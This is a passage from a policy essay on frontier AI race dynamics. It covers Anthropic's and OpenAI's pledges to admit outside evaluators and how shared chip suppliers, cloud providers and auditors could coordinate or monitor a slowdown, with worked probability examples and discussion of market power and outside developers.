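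The acceleration does not break Anthropic's pledge, because the company promised to admit evaluators but only asked for a slowdown that everyone would join. Mowshowitz likewise reads its share filing to mean that Anthropic will accept evaluators but will slow down only if the industry does. Slowing down could make a developer lose the race, while admitting evaluators requires it to give up some secrecy and staff time. By late November, the companies had begun to act on the commitment to admit evaluators, and METR's findings gave no sign that Anthropic had slowed down.

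Anthropic's contracts make a pause less attractive. It cannot cancel most of its cloud agreements, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that they could reduce its profits if demand weakens. SpaceXAI's full monthly fee of $3.1 billion would equal 55 per cent of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. Unlike a firm in Lee and Wilde's patent race, Anthropic would have to keep paying for unused capacity. It could still survive a pause, since it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. The greater obstacle to pausing is that its rivals might continue.

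### Copying or a common response

Altman's pledge looks like imitation because it repeated a specific promise on the day a rival made it. It is closer to the behaviour in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, where players tended to do what their opponent had just done, than to the imitation in the race simulations, where players copy neighbours who earn more. Altman cannot have been copying Anthropic because it earned more from its commitment, since it had no time to profit before he matched it. Concern for reputation would produce the same response, because a company that had just suffered a serious incident would look careless if it refused.

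However, both companies were also reacting to the same events. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) observed on 19 August that frontier development already seemed to have slowed, although the companies had no formal agreement. He mentioned a White House plan to vet new models and a proposal by Hassabis for an industry standards body. OpenAI had let METR researchers investigate the Hugging Face incident on its premises before Altman made his pledge, so some outside evaluation would probably have happened without Anthropic's example.

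The November agreements strengthen the case that outside pressure influenced OpenAI. OpenAI presented them as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Mowshowitz points out that the company did not mention Altman's pledge. California sued OpenAI over its safety practices that same week. The agreements also leave out employee-like access, the detail OpenAI most clearly took from Anthropic, so Anthropic's example seems to have influenced OpenAI's promises more than its actions.

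Amodei had written in June that Anthropic's peers were coming round to positions it had held for years. He has an interest in seeing it that way, and they may have just looked at the same evidence. Copying would be a more convincing explanation if developers that had no serious incident also adopted embedded evaluators without a law requiring it. So far there is little sign of this. Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much safety testing still took place inside the companies in mid-November, including at Google DeepMind.

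### Suppliers and evaluators as pivotal players

A shared supplier can slow several developers without any of them falling behind the others. Suppose six developers each have a discovery rate of 0.1 a year, as in Loury's model. The expected wait for the first discovery is 20 months, and each developer has a 17 per cent chance of winning. If only one developer halves its rate, its chance drops to 9 per cent. If a shared chip supplier halves everyone's rate, the wait doubles to 40 months and each developer's chance stays at 17 per cent. The fear that a rival will press ahead discourages each company from slowing down alone, but it doesn't apply when the supplier slows them all equally.

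Suppliers are also well placed to monitor a slowdown. The FTC found that cloud companies received data on their partners' models and future computing needs, so they might notice preparations for a large training run long before the public did. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster detection can make restraint possible. But suppliers earn money when developers expand, so they are unlikely to limit sales unless a government requires it or the developers agree.

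An auditor can become a hub by working for several companies. In one version of the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, a single auditor tests several companies' models, and all the companies pause if any model fails. This assures each company that its rivals will pause too, but it also means that one mistaken result stops them all. If each of 12 safe models had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing by mistake, the group would face a 46 per cent chance of an unnecessary pause. The auditor would need a quick way to check a failed test before the companies pause.

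When evaluators can miss dangers, sharing one makes disaster more likely if it takes both companies failing together, but less likely if a single failure is enough. Suppose two companies' systems have the same dangerous flaw, and any evaluator has a 10 per cent chance of overlooking it. With separate, independent evaluators, there is a 1 per cent chance that both companies go unwarned and a 19 per cent chance that at least one does. If they share an evaluator that makes the same judgment about both, each of these chances is 10 per cent.

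METR has examined both OpenAI and Anthropic, so weaknesses in its methods could affect what the public knows about both. In the Hugging Face investigation, its researchers and a colleague from another organisation had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. According to Mother Jones, the colleague, Ryan Greenblatt, later said the agents' analysis was often wrong or overconfident. Using several evaluators with different methods, as OpenAI has begun to do, reduces this risk.

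A shared evaluator could also pass technical knowledge from one rival to another. Anthropic removed parts of METR's report because it feared they would show other developers how to go faster. Such redactions stop the report from becoming a collaboration link between rivals, but they also make METR's conclusions harder to check.

### Market power and countries outside the network

A supplier with the power to slow developers for safety could also use it to benefit its own business. Anthropic warned investors that cloud companies might favour their own models when they set prices or allocate computing power, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it released its report, said that the partnerships could lock developers in and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". Giving Google or Amazon discretion to limit rivals' access for safety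 reasons would add to these problems. A chip manufacturer without competing models would be more neutral, and a public rule that applied equally to all its customers would make it harder for the manufacturer to favour some of them.

A promise by a few large companies to slow down could also protect them from newcomers. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear that government intervention would mainly preserve the profits of established firms. This objection is strongest against rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and weaker against a limit on the largest training runs, which small companies cannot afford anyway.

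Governments and companies outside the network are a harder problem. Suppose two of the six developers in the earlier example buy their chips elsewhere and keep their full speed. If the other four halve their speed, the expected wait rises to only 30 months, and the chance that an outsider wins rises from 33 to 50 per cent. If the risk of disaster is 60 per cent when an outsider wins and 20 per cent when one of the four wins, the slowdown reduces the overall risk only if the extra time cuts the four developers' risk below about 7 per cent.

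The result depends mainly on how close the outsiders are. If each moved at only a fifth of the others' original speed, cutting the four developers' risk from 20 to 16 per cent would be enough. A government considering limits on chips or computing power would therefore need a good estimate of how quickly developers beyond its reach could advance without the restricted resources. It would also have to revise that estimate as they found other suppliers.
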